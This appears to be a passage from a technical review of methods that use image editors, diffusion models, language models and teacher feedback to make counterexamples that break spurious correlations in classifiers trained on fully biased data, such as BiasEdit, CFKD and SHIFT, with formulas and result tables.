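A generator can also learn a feature that nobody intended. In *A2*, An, Kim and colleagues adapt a generator to the training images on which a biased network has the highest losses, because these are usually conflicting. They also tried this on BAR, a set of photographs of six activities in which every training image shows its activity in the usual kind of place. Because there were no conflicting images to find, the method selected pictures with several racing cars, whereas most pictures of racing showed only one. The generator then added cars to the other pictures and did not learn to change the place. Accuracy still rose from 63.10% to 71.15%, perhaps because the number of cars was itself a spurious cue.

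Someone who knows what the labels mean could detect these failures by looking at a few translated images. In the colour example, a green 0 labelled "red" is obviously wrong, and can be fixed by giving it the target class's label. It is then a correct counterexample for colour, just as it was for shape under the old label. The generator makes the same picture in both cases, and a person has to decide which label it gets.

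## Can pretrained image models supply the missing examples?

CDvG and BLADE train their generators on the same biased images as the classifier, so a generator for BFFHQ learns about faces only from young women and old men. A pretrained image model has usually learned from a far larger collection of captioned web pictures. Some of these show old women and are labeled that way, so the model has seen examples that don't follow BFFHQ's correlation between age and gender, with separate words for the two. A user can therefore ask an image editor to turn an old man into an old woman, even though the classifier's training set contains no old women.

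The user still has to say which feature to change. BiasEdit, the method of Seo and colleagues, tries to find that feature automatically.

### How BiasEdit chooses a feature

BiasEdit first uses LLaVA, a vision-language model, to list keywords for every training image. For a picture of a doctor, these might be "male", "tie" and "glasses". Let *W<sub>a</sub>* be 1 if an image's list contains keyword *a*, and let *Z<sub>c</sub>* be 1 if the image belongs to class *c*. A keyword is a candidate for class *c* only if it makes that class more likely:

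$$P(Z_c=1\mid W_a=1)>P(Z_c=1)$$

From the candidates, the program picks the keyword with the highest mutual information,

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z_c;W_a)=H(Z_c)-H(Z_c\mid W_a)$$

where *H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing whether the keyword is present reduces uncertainty about the class. The program leaves out the keyword that names the class itself, such as "young".

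At a ratio of 0%, this procedure chose "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones, "forest" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, and "black" for cats and "brown" for dogs. Without the mutual information criterion, it chose rare words such as "snacks" and "brazil" for the faces. A word that appears only once always passes the first condition, because every image that has it belongs to the same class. Without the first condition, it chose "man" for both age groups. With two classes, the mutual information criterion alone always chooses the same keyword for both, because a keyword reduces uncertainty about each class by the same amount.

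The procedure doesn't need conflicting images. Seo and colleagues compared it with B2T, which looks for keywords in the images that a classifier gets wrong. B2T's top keywords were "man" and "woman" when 5% of the faces were conflicting, but "glasses" and "jugglings" when none were. BiasEdit's top keywords were the same in both cases.

### Why mutual information can't identify the bias

Suppose that half of the training faces are young women and half are old men, so the class has an entropy of 1 bit. If LLaVA lists "woman" for every young face and for no old one, the keyword removes all uncertainty about the class:

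$$\mathrm{MI}=1-0=1\text{ bit}$$

But "smooth skin" would also score 1 bit, the maximum, if LLaVA listed it for every young face and no old one. A keyword that perfectly indicates the bias therefore gets the same score as one that perfectly indicates the intended feature. Seo and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formula and the definition of fully biased data.

In practice, the tie rarely arises because LLaVA mentions some things more often than others. If a keyword appears for a share *r* of one class and never for the other, its mutual information is

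$$1-\Big(1-\frac{r}{2}\Big)\,H\!\Big(\frac{1-r}{2-r}\Big)$$

where *H* is now the binary entropy. If "woman" appears for 90% of the young faces and "smooth skin" for 30%, they score 0.76 and 0.17 bits. "Woman" wins, although both features may be visible in every picture of a young person. The ranking therefore depends on LLaVA's vocabulary, and the bias won't always be the feature that it mentions more often.

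Leaving out the class name removes one description of the intended feature, but others can remain. On Colored MNIST, the top keywords for 0 and 1 were "red" and "orange". But "thin" came third for the 1s at a ratio of 0%, and "circle" came third for the 0s at 1% and 5%. Both words describe the digit's shape. If "circle" had come first, the program would have prompted the editor to change the shape of the 0s while keeping their label.

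The class names also give BiasEdit an advantage over CDvG and BLADE. If people had labelled the red 0s and green 1s by colour, CDvG and BLADE would still change the colour. BiasEdit would leave out "red" and "green" because they are class names, which could move "circle" and "thin" to the top. It would then correctly change the shape and keep the colour. The names are the outside information that distinguishes labelling by digit from labelling by colour, so they have to describe the classes, which names such as "class A" and "class B" do not.

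### Accuracy with edited images

BiasEdit uses Step1X-Edit, an image editor that follows written instructions, to make two new images from each training image. A bias edit changes the detected feature and keeps the label, so a young woman becomes a young man labelled "young". A target edit changes the intended feature and the label, so the same young woman becomes an old woman labelled "old". Both edits produce counterexamples, and the classifier trains on these together with the original images.

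The table compares BiasEdit with standard training at ratios of 0% and 5%, with accuracy on conflicting test images first and on aligned ones second.

| Benchmark | Standard training, 0% | BiasEdit, 0% | Standard training, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.56% / 99.96% | 91.28% / 96.62% | 76.79% / 99.38% |
| BFFHQ | 37.96% / 99.32% | 62.46% / 98.93% | 76.88% / 99.16% |
| Dogs and Cats | 20.03% / 97.32% | 59.04% / 96.91% | 56.55% / 96.00% |
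| Waterbirds | 21.74% / 95.09% | 58.28% / 91.49% | 46.00% / 94.05% |

BiasEdit greatly improved accuracy on conflicting images and lost at most 3.6 points on aligned ones. On every benchmark, its mean accuracy was higher than that of any reweighting, contrastive or augmentation method in the same comparison. On three of the four benchmarks, it also did better on conflicting images than standard training with 5% real counterexamples. The exception was BFFHQ, where training with real photographs of old women and young men gave accuracy about 14 points higher than training with edited ones.

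Seo and colleagues did not test CDvG or BLADE, so the figures here come from papers that used different settings. On Colored MNIST, BiasEdit's unbiased accuracy is about 92% if a tenth of the test images are aligned, compared with over 96% for the other two methods. On the conflicting faces of BFFHQ, BiasEdit reaches 62.46%, compared with 55.56% for BLADE and 48.80% for CDvG. This pattern makes sense, because separating gender from age requires knowledge of the world that recolouring a digit does not.

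The classifiers still rely on the bias. If half of the test faces are aligned, BiasEdit's answers match the person's true age group in 80.7% of cases and the one that the original correlation predicts from gender in 68.2%. This is odd, because successful edits would make two-thirds of the training images conflicting. There would be two old women for every young one, so a classifier that used only gender should have learned to answer "old" for women. But BiasEdit's errors still mostly follow the original correlation.

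Some edits may have failed. Another possible reason is that every counterexample is an edited image and every aligned example is a real one. If editing leaves traces that a network can detect, the network can fit the training data by following gender in real photographs and doing the opposite in edited ones. It would then follow gender on the test images, which are all real. One could test this explanation by also running the aligned photographs through the editor, with an instruction that changes neither age nor gender.

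Seo and colleagues also tried BiasEdit on their dataset of web pictures of doctors and nurses, which is not fully biased. The edits raised accuracy on conflicting images by 9.1 points, to 53.08%, but lowered it on aligned images by 4.1 points, so the mean of the two rose by only 2.5 points. When 22 people rated 80 of the edited pictures, they gave them 4.1 out of 5 for making the right change and 4.3 for preserving everything else. Edits can therefore look good to people without helping a classifier much.

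The method can handle more than one bias by using several keywords per class. On CelebA photos where smiling was strongly correlated with both gender and age, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.90% to 63.41%.

### Which new images help

The next table gives the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy for classifiers trained on different sets of images, all starting from fully biased data.

| Training images | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats | Waterbirds |
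|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 50.26% | 68.64% | 58.67% | 58.42% |
| Originals + bias edits | 94.40% | 78.93% | 73.38% | 66.87% |
| Originals + target edits | 63.10% | 75.46% | 68.97% | 72.02% |
| Originals + both | 93.95% | 80.70% | 77.98% | 74.88% |
| Random sample of the row above, same size as the originals | 92.70% | 80.33% | 73.10% | 74.07% |
| Originals + images generated from text | 69.05% | 62.02% | 61.79% | 62.02% |

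BiasEdit triples the size of the training set, but the larger size is not the main reason it helps. Randomly sampling the enlarged set down to its original size lowered performance by 4.9 points on Dogs and Cats and by no more than 1.3 points on the other datasets.

Bias edits produce all of the gain on the digits, whereas target edits help more on the birds, possibly because the easier edit differs between the two datasets. Recolouring a 0 is easier than redrawing it as a 1 in the same colour, but replacing a small bird may be easier than replacing the whole landscape behind it.

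The two kinds of edit also differ in where the intended feature comes from. In a bias edit it comes from the real image and the editor only has to preserve it, whereas in a target edit the editor generates it. If the editor makes people look old by giving them grey hair and glasses, the classifier may learn that grey hair and glasses mean "old".

### Editing or generating from text

To test whether editing was necessary, Seo and colleagues had LLaVA describe each training image, changed the bias or target attribute in the description, and gave the new text to a text-to-image model. Adding the generated images lowered mean accuracy on BFFHQ from 68.64% to 62.02%. They helped on the other three benchmarks, but much less than edited images did.

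Seo and colleagues explain that a text description leaves out details such as pose and camera angle, so images generated from it don't reproduce them. An image-editing model can keep these details because it starts from the original image.

*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on NICO, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, some of them rare. Standard training reached 35.0% worst-group accuracy. Adding 229,000 images generated from simple captions gave 33.5%, which is within the variation between runs. The paper's method, DecoupleGen, fine-tunes the text-to-image model on each training image so that one new word stands for that object and another for its context. It then generates the same object in a context named in ordinary words. DecoupleGen raised worst-group accuracy to 49.2%.

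However, generating from text can work without a personal word for each object. A method called Feedback Guidance uses the same simple captions but steers generation with the entropy of a standard classifier's predictions, and it also reached 49.2% on NICO. The method might not work on fully biased data, because a colour classifier would be confident that a green 0 is a 1, so its uncertainty would not identify the counterexamples.

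Editing only part of an image can leave the rest implausible. In an example from Liang and colleagues, erasing a skier from a slope leaves the skis floating, so a believable picture would have to move the skis too. Their method can move objects, and it then uses a pretrained segmentation model to discard pictures that still contain a person. The images in BiasEdit's benchmarks mostly show one object or face, so they hardly test this problem.

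### Diffusion methods that look for conflicting images

Other debiasing methods also use diffusion models but depend on conflicting images to guide them. In *DiffInject*, Ko, Jo and colleagues (2024) train a deliberately biased classifier and assume that the ten training images with the highest losses conflict with the bias. A diffusion model then mixes its internal representations of these images with those of randomly chosen aligned images. Each generated image gets the label of the high-loss image.

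With 1% conflicting images, DiffInject raised unbiased accuracy from 60.68% to 81.90% on BFFHQ and from 32.59% to 85.58% on Colored MNIST. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting images, it reached only 33.11%, compared with 41.68% for standard training. Ko and colleagues say the generated images failed to capture the corruptions. They tested only ratios of 1% and 5%. At 0%, the ten images with the highest losses would all be aligned, and mixing them with other aligned images would not produce a green 0.

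The diffusion model used for the faces was trained on FFHQ, the collection from which BFFHQ comes. Its training images probably included old women and young men, and possibly some of the test photographs. The model therefore contains the information DiffInject needs to generate the missing faces, but at 0% DiffInject has no conflicting image to use as a guide to which faces are missing.

In Diffusing DeBias, Ciranni and colleagues train a biased network on 1,000 images per class from a generator that isn't pretrained. They then look for real training images on which the network has unusually high losses. The network correctly classified 89% of Waterbirds images and 96% of BFFHQ images as aligned or conflicting. In their setup, 5% of the Waterbirds training images and 0.5% of the BFFHQ ones were conflicting, so calling every BFFHQ image aligned would have been 99.5% accurate but would have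 found no conflicting images.

Their test closest to full bias used BAR, the photographs of activities in their usual places. Using the biased network's losses to weight the training images raised accuracy from 51.85% to 72.81%. If the training photographs really include no unusual places, the weighting cannot have emphasised true counterexamples, but it may have emphasised images where the place was less typical or less visible. This is hard to check because BAR has no labels for the place.

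*Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) takes a similar approach to *DiffInject* and *Diffusing DeBias*. It combines bias amplification with a language model and a latent diffusion model, which generates images in a compressed form. Amplifying the bias can expose training images that conflict with it, but a fully biased training set has none.

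| Method | Source of the generator's knowledge | How it decides what to change | Lowest ratio in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | broad pretraining | keywords linked to the class, minus the class name | 0% |
| DiffInject | pretraining on a related image collection | images with the highest losses | 1% |
| Diffusing DeBias | the biased training set | images that a biased network gets wrong | 0.5%, or possibly 0% on BAR |
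| DecoupleGen | broad pretraining | names of contexts or co-occurring objects | no fixed ratio; rare combinations |

### Counterfactual text

Language models can make counterexamples for text classifiers in much the same way. In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for phrases in the hypotheses that predict the label. He ranked each phrase *w* for each label *l* by

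$$\log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

The top phrase for contradictions in SNLI, a standard dataset, was "nobody is". It occurs 1,784 times, always with the label "contradiction".

The correlation is therefore complete for this phrase but not for the dataset. A classifier given only the hypotheses reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If the hypotheses were fully biased, it could have got close to 100%.

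To break the correlations, a language model rewrote the premise and changed the label while keeping the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved the boys in the premise to an indoor trampoline, so the premise contradicted the hypothesis instead of supporting it. This is the textual equivalent of a target edit, because it keeps the suspicious phrase and changes the content that should determine the label. Two language models checked the results, and the program discarded any example on which they disagreed.

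Fine-tuning on these examples and an equal number of ordinary ones raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both the original and the rewritten version correctly. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the pairs used to measure consistency came from the same rewriting process as the fine-tuning examples and targeted the same kind of phrases, so the gain may not extend to other spurious cues.

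In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) choose which parts of a text to rewrite by training several classifiers and finding the words that matter most to each one. They assume that words important to most of the classifiers determine the label and that words important to only a few are spurious. A language model then rewrites the parts containing words assumed to determine the label, so that the label changes, and keeps the parts containing words assumed to be spurious.

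In most of Jin and colleagues' experiments on ordinary inference and sentiment datasets, COBA worked better than other augmentation methods. On fully biased data, however, the text classifiers that vote could all rely on the bias, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks all relied on colour. COBA would then treat the bias words as the ones that determine the label, rewrite them and change the label to match, so the new text would follow the same spurious correlation as the old.

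### Could the pretrained model do the classifying?

A model that can turn a young face into an old one must have learned something about age, so it might be simpler to have a pretrained model classify the test images directly, without training on the biased data. BiasEdit's first step already comes close to this, because LLaVA's keywords can include the class name, which the program has to remove.

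Classifying images directly with a pretrained model sometimes fails. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, which can match images with descriptions, on the UrbanCars benchmark. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car. Choosing the description closest to each image gave 50.00% accuracy overall and 0% in the worst group. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen image features reached 81.18% overall and 38.71% in the worst group. The class names may partly explain the failure, since "urban" and "country" describe backgrounds as well as cars.

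PRISM, a method for removing bias from CLIP's features, did not help either. It uses a language model to guess the biases from the class names, and it lowered the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 38.71% to 3.23%. When Mertia and colleagues gave it the correct names of both biases, the accuracy was still only 17.74%. They suggest that removing the directions for these biases also removes information about the class.

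These results don't show how a frozen encoder would perform without counterexamples, because the UrbanCars training set contains some. Mertia and colleagues' own method needs counterexamples because, like SelecMix, it searches for images from different classes that share a bias feature.

Even if a pretrained model classifies well, a smaller one can still be worth training. Liang and colleagues point out that many applications lack the memory and computing power that large models need. Edited images can then transfer knowledge from the large model to the small one. Relabelling the original training images with the large model would not do this, because their labels are already correct and the missing combinations would still be missing. If unlabelled target images were available, though, the large model could label those, and the small classifier could learn from real counterexamples instead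 of edited ones.

Seo and colleagues do not report how well LLaVA or another pretrained model classifies their test images, and they train their own networks for the photographs from random weights. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the pretrained models' knowledge the edits transfer. BiasEdit's 62.46% accuracy on conflicting faces would be close to the best possible result if LLaVA's own accuracy on them were 65%. If it were 95%, most of what LLaVA could contribute would not be reaching the smaller classifier.

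## Can a person or teacher model identify the wrong feature?

BiasEdit uses class names and keyword counts to guess which feature is irrelevant, and the guess can be wrong. Somebody who knows what the labels mean could correct it, but may never have noticed the bias. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) therefore gives the teacher, which can be a person or another model, an easier task. It alters a training image until the classifier's prediction changes, and the teacher then judges whether the image now belongs to a different class.

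Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method after a problem with microscope images of rat ovaries. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) Toxicologists count two kinds of follicle, primordial and growing, which differ in how many layers of cells surround them. A network trained to find and classify follicles had high test accuracy. Heatmaps of the pixels that supported its decisions showed neither the expected use of cell layers nor what the network used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on the same follicles and altered images until its answer changed. The altered follicles had grown or shrunk, which suggested that the classifier relied on size.

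### One round of CFKD

On the red zeros and green ones, a round would go as follows:

1. Standard training produces a classifier, which probably relies on colour.
2. The program takes a red 0 and alters it until the classifier confidently answers "1". Changing the colour is enough, so the result is a green 0.
3. The teacher compares the two images and answers that the class has not changed.
4. The program adds the green 0 to the training data with the label 0.
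5. After doing the same for the other images, it retrains the classifier.

The teacher's first answer puts an image in one of the two empty cells.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 0 | 1,000 real images | 1 altered image |
| Labelled 1 | none | 1,000 real images |

If every red 0 produces a green 0 and every green 1 produces a red 1, each of the four combinations of colour and digit has 1,000 images. Even a single green 0 contradicts the colour rule, but a network can memorise one image among 2,001.

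Bender and colleagues call the green 0 a false counterfactual, because the classifier's prediction changed but the true class did not. Turning the red 0 into a 1 of any colour would give a true counterfactual. The 2023 version of CFKD adds both kinds to the training data with the teacher's label. The algorithm in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender explain that true counterfactuals usually fall into groups that are already large. For a classifier that relies on colour, a true counterfactual of a red 0 is most likely a green 1, and the training set already has many of those.

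The teacher supplies the information about whether the labels mean shape or colour. If they meant colour, the teacher would label the same green 0 as having changed class. CFKD therefore doesn't need the bias to be easier to learn than the intended feature. If the labels meant colour and the classifier had learned colour, the teacher would accept the altered images and the classifier would stay the same, whereas CDvG and BLADE would damage it.

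### Altering the image

Changing pixels directly tends to produce an adversarial perturbation, which tells the teacher nothing. The 2023 version instead uses a generative model *g* that turns a list of numbers *z* into an image. It changes *z* in small steps that raise the classifier's probability for the target class *c′*:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f_{c'}\big(g(z)\big)$$

Here η is the step size. The search continues until the probability reaches 0.8, because an image right at the decision boundary would do little to move that boundary. Searching much further could destroy the connection between the altered image and the original.

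The generative model keeps altered images similar to the training images. This is a problem when the data are fully biased, because the training images include green 1s but no green 0s. The search may therefore turn a red 0 into a green 1. The teacher would rightly accept this change, but the data would still contain no green 0s or red 1s. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues mention this kind of failure, in which a method only swaps the majority groups with each other. They use a different search method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), to avoid it. SCE tries to change only one feature per altered image. When it makes several altered images from the same original, it prevents the later ones from repeating an earlier change.

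Changing one feature at a time favours a green 0 over a green 1, but the generative model must still generate a combination absent from its training data. StarGAN managed this with digits but did much worse with faces, so success probably depends on the images here too.

### Feedback accuracy

CFKD also has its own way of choosing a version of the classifier, which it needs because validation images with the same empty cells can't reveal the bias. The program alters validation images and computes the feedback accuracy, the share of altered images whose class the teacher agrees has changed:

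$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{N_{\text{accepted}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If the teacher accepts 10 of 200 altered images before retraining and 170 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 5% to 85%. None of the original images has to conflict with the bias.

Feedback accuracy depends on the image generator as well as the classifier. Suppose the generator turns every red 0 into a green 1. The teacher accepts all of them, and a classifier that uses only colour scores 100%. A good classifier can also score badly if the generator cannot turn a 0 into a convincing 1.

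### Tests with a few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study, the source of the earlier results for Group DRO and DFR, also tested CFKD on the same five datasets. In those earlier results, the first four datasets each had two rare groups. The study also used a version of each with only one rare group, where the bias feature varied freely within the class without the rare group.

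The researchers made four altered images from each original, ran one round and retrained only the network's last layer. An oracle, a network trained on data with equal groups, took the place of a human teacher. The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, then the worst-group accuracy. The third column shows the best mean among four other methods, all given the true group labels.

| Dataset | Standard training, mean / worst | Best other method, mean | CFKD, mean / worst |
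|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1% / 1.8% | 79.6% | 94.5% / 88.3% |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1% / 12.0% | 92.4% | 91.5% / 78.0% |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3% / 7.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% / 51.2% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4% / 1.0% | 80.5% | 86.6% / 84.4% |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 72.7% / 38.2% | 74.5% | 79.1% / 52.1% |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 76.2% / 40.6% | 78.6% | 87.2% / 67.9% |
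| Tumours, two rare groups | 55.3% / 9.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% / 45.9% |
| Tumours, one rare group | 75.4% / 42.1% | 81.8% | 75.4% / 36.2% |
| Follicles | 72.5% / 48.1% | 82.7% | 83.9% / 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest mean in six of the nine cases. Its striking result on the squares came from changing only the last layer, so the earlier layers must already have represented the brightness of the small square, even though the classifier almost ignored it. A network trained on fully biased data might not learn the intended feature that well, in which case retraining the last layer would help little.

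In one of the two tumour datasets, CFKD left mean accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy by about six points. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered images and could not find the cause. Some changes affected the cells and others the colour of the tissue, but without expertise in pathology they couldn't judge whether the images were realistic or what their true class was. Other users would also find this kind of error hard to diagnose.

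These results are optimistic because the oracle had to be trained on balanced data. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone who had such data should train the classifier on it directly. They used oracles to make large experiments practical and reproducible, and reported that human feedback gave comparable results in one experiment.

None of the nine datasets was fully biased. The classifier and the image generator had both seen at least eight examples of every group. For empty groups, Delzer and Bender cite the 2023 experiments as evidence that CFKD can reduce bias even when the correlation is exactly 1. Those experiments are a good reason to expect CFKD to work at a ratio of 0%, but the accuracies in the table don't show how well it would work there. Bender helped invent CFKD, so the 2026 study is not a fully independent test, although it does report a clear failure.

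### What the feedback costs

One dataset requires 4,000 judgements, because each of the 800 training and 200 validation images has four altered versions. At five seconds each, a person would need about five and a half hours, and a pathologist might need much longer per image. With ten digit classes, each image can be altered towards nine others, so the same procedure would require 36,000 judgements per thousand images. Delzer and Bender tested only two-class tasks and warn that the number of altered images could become infeasible with more classes.

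An expert can save time by judging similar changes together. Bender and colleagues' 2023 paper describes an interface that plots the difference between each original and its altered version as a point, so that similar changes should lie close together. The expert then draws a box around a cluster of irrelevant changes to reject them all at once. This is less precise than judging each change separately, because the plot may not separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

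The cost has to be weighed against the difficulty of naming every bias in advance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, point out that a small class can have many accidental biases. Suppose that an irrelevant feature has two equally likely values. The probability that all *n* examples of the class share the same value is

$$2\cdot\Big(\frac12\Big)^{n}=2^{\,1-n}$$

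With five examples, each feature has about a 6% probability of being constant within the class by chance, so about six of 100 independent features would be. The other class may still contain exceptions, so the data aren't necessarily fully biased. Nobody could be expected to list these features beforehand, but a teacher can judge an altered image without knowing which of them the classifier has learned.

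Hackstein and Bender also tested CFKD on data with one small class, altering 1,000 images and again using an oracle. On a task with 100 face images in the small class and 1,000 in the other, CFKD achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 89.6%. A classifier trained on equal numbers from each class in every batch scored 77.6%.

### Judging a direction once

A disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) cuts the cost further by asking for one judgement per kind of change. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, start with a frozen pretrained encoder, such as the image half of CLIP, which turns an image into an embedding *z*. They then split the embedding into components along separate directions. Ideally, one direction stands for hair colour, another for beards and so on. To alter component *k*, the program reverses its sign:

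$$z'=z-2c_k v_k$$

where *v<sub>k</sub>* is the direction and *c<sub>k</sub>* the amount of it in this image. A diffusion model turns *z′* back into a picture, using a second code from the original image to preserve the remaining details.

To correct a particular classifier, the program can instead choose the size of the change so that the classifier's score is exactly reversed. If **w** contains the weights of a linear approximation to the classifier, the change is

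$$\delta=-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k$$

Suppose an image has a score of 2 and each unit of component *k* adds 0.5 to the score. The program moves the embedding by −8 units along that component, so the score becomes 2 − 8 × 0.5 = −2. If each unit added only 0.01, the same change in score would require a move of 400 units, probably far outside the range of realistic pictures.

A person looks at pictures altered along each direction and decides once whether that direction is relevant to the class. With *N* components, *M* classifiers to correct and *K* altered images per component, this takes *N* decisions instead of the *N* × *M* × *K* needed to judge each image separately. For 20 components, five classifiers and 50 images per component, that is 20 decisions instead of 5,000.

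DiDAE is also much faster than SCE because it does not search for each image by repeated small steps. On the squares, DiDAE made about 64 altered images per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 0.02 for SCE. At those speeds, 4,000 images take about a minute with DiDAE and more than two days with SCE.

Classifiers corrected using DiDAE were slightly less accurate than those corrected using SCE. On the squares, CFKD with SCE closed 88.8% of the gap between the original mean group accuracy and 100%. With DiDAE, it closed 82.6% when the directions came from known properties of the images, and 75.7% when they came from singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions of greatest variation. On the blond-hair task, SCE closed 23.4% of the gap and DiDAE 20.4%.

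Bender and Morik trained on data in which 98% of images followed the correlation, so DiDAE's performance at 100% is unknown. Separate directions would be harder to find at 100%. If the only images are red 0s and green 1s, colour and shape always change together, and the direction of greatest variation combines the two. Reversing it turns a red 0 into a green 1. Labels for colour and shape don't help, because the two sets of labels are identical on these images. The directions would have to come from other data, in which colour and shape vary separately. For the squares, Bender and Morik separated the features in advance by training the encoder to predict the square's position, the square's brightness and the background's brightness.

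### Training on altered images without a teacher

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, also train on images altered to change a classifier's prediction, but they label each image with the class the alteration was meant to induce instead of asking anyone for the true class. A picture of a waterbird, altered until the classifier predicts "landbird", gets the label "landbird" even if it still shows a waterbird.

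For an image *x* and a target class *ỹ*, their method looks for an altered image *x′* that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\gamma L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the last keeps the number of altered values low. *L* is the classifier's loss for the target class. The function *q̂* estimates how typical the altered image is of that class, and γ, τ and β are constants. A new classifier then trains only on the altered images.

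Such labels could reduce bias because Sadiku and colleagues choose the target classes at random. The original background therefore no longer predicts the label, and the new classifier has to learn from whatever the alteration added. If the term for typical images makes the alteration add features of the target bird, the new classifier can learn those. Limiting the number of altered values may also favour changing a small bird over changing a whole landscape.

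On ordinary Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.05%, compared with 64.97% for standard training on the original images, while overall test accuracy was about one point lower. When the alterations were adversarial or were made without a term favoring typical images, worst-group accuracy was between 56.58% and 63.04%, which suggests that the combination of plausible and sparse changes matters.

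Sadiku and colleagues did not test the method on fully biased data. Their smallest Waterbirds group had 56 training images, and they started from a pretrained ResNet-50. On fully biased data, the method could reinforce the bias. If the first classifier uses colour, turning a red 0 green is enough to make it answer "1", and the method would label the green 0 as a 1. CFKD would label the same picture 0. The term for typical images could also change the shape, but this would produce a green 1 labelled 1, which is another bias-aligned example. Without a teacher, any preference for shape would have to come from the pretrained weights or the way the method alters images.

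### Removing a direction inside the classifier

A person's judgement can also change the classifier directly, without new images. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Delzer and Bender tested alongside CFKD, looks for a direction in the network's internal representation that stands for the bias feature. One version, P-ClArC, replaces the representation *h* of each image by

$$h'=h-v\,v^{\top}(h-\bar h)$$

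where *v* is the direction, with length 1, and *h̄* is the average representation of images without the bias feature. All images then have the same value along *v*, so the later layers can't use it. A second version, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation alone and penalises the classifier for being sensitive to that direction.

ClArC finds the direction by comparing images of the same class with and without the bias feature, such as red 0s and green 0s. It can still work when one combination of class and colour is missing, such as green 0s, because the other class may contain both colours. Its inventors tested it in that situation. It can't work when each class has only one colour, because comparing red 0s with green 1s gives a direction that mixes colour and shape, and removing that direction also removes the average difference between the classes.

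Even when the direction is available, removing it may be less effective than training on altered images. Bender and Morik compared the two methods on classifiers that used frozen embeddings. On the squares, removing the direction raised mean group accuracy from 73.4% to 87.6%, while training on altered images raised it to 92.4%. On blond hair, removing the direction raised it from 55.0% to 66.8%, and training on altered images raised it to 72.3%. They suggest that an embedding stores the same information along several directions, so removing one leaves some of the information in place, whereas altering the image changes all of them.

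### SHIFT and the biographies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that, unlike ClArC, doesn't require examples within each class. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a language model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders learn these features from general text, where gender and profession vary separately, so the biased training set doesn't have to separate them.

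The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the data were fully biased. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT then corrected it in four steps:

1. The program estimates how much each internal feature affects the classifier's answers and lists the most influential ones.
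2. A person reads passages on which a feature is active and decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. As an option, it retrains the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off.

The test set contained equal numbers of men and women in both professions. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched the profession associated with the person's gender in training. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the last column.

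| Method | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Removing random features | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Removing neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, using a list of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Removing the gender features raised accuracy on the conflicting biographies from 24.5% to 84.5%, and retraining raised it to 91.1%, by the calculation used earlier for Waterbirds. SHIFT came close to matching training on balanced data, although the classifier never saw a female professor or a male nurse. Retraining on fully biased data helped because the classifier could no longer use the gender features and had to rely on the remaining ones. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, removing the features alone lowered accuracy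 on professions, and retraining restored it.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a person's judgement can make up for missing counterexamples. But gender in biographies is an easy case, because names and pronouns mark it clearly and the people inspecting the features knew what they were looking for. The result also depends on the autoencoder having separate features for gender and profession. For subtler biases, it may not separate the biased feature from the intended one.

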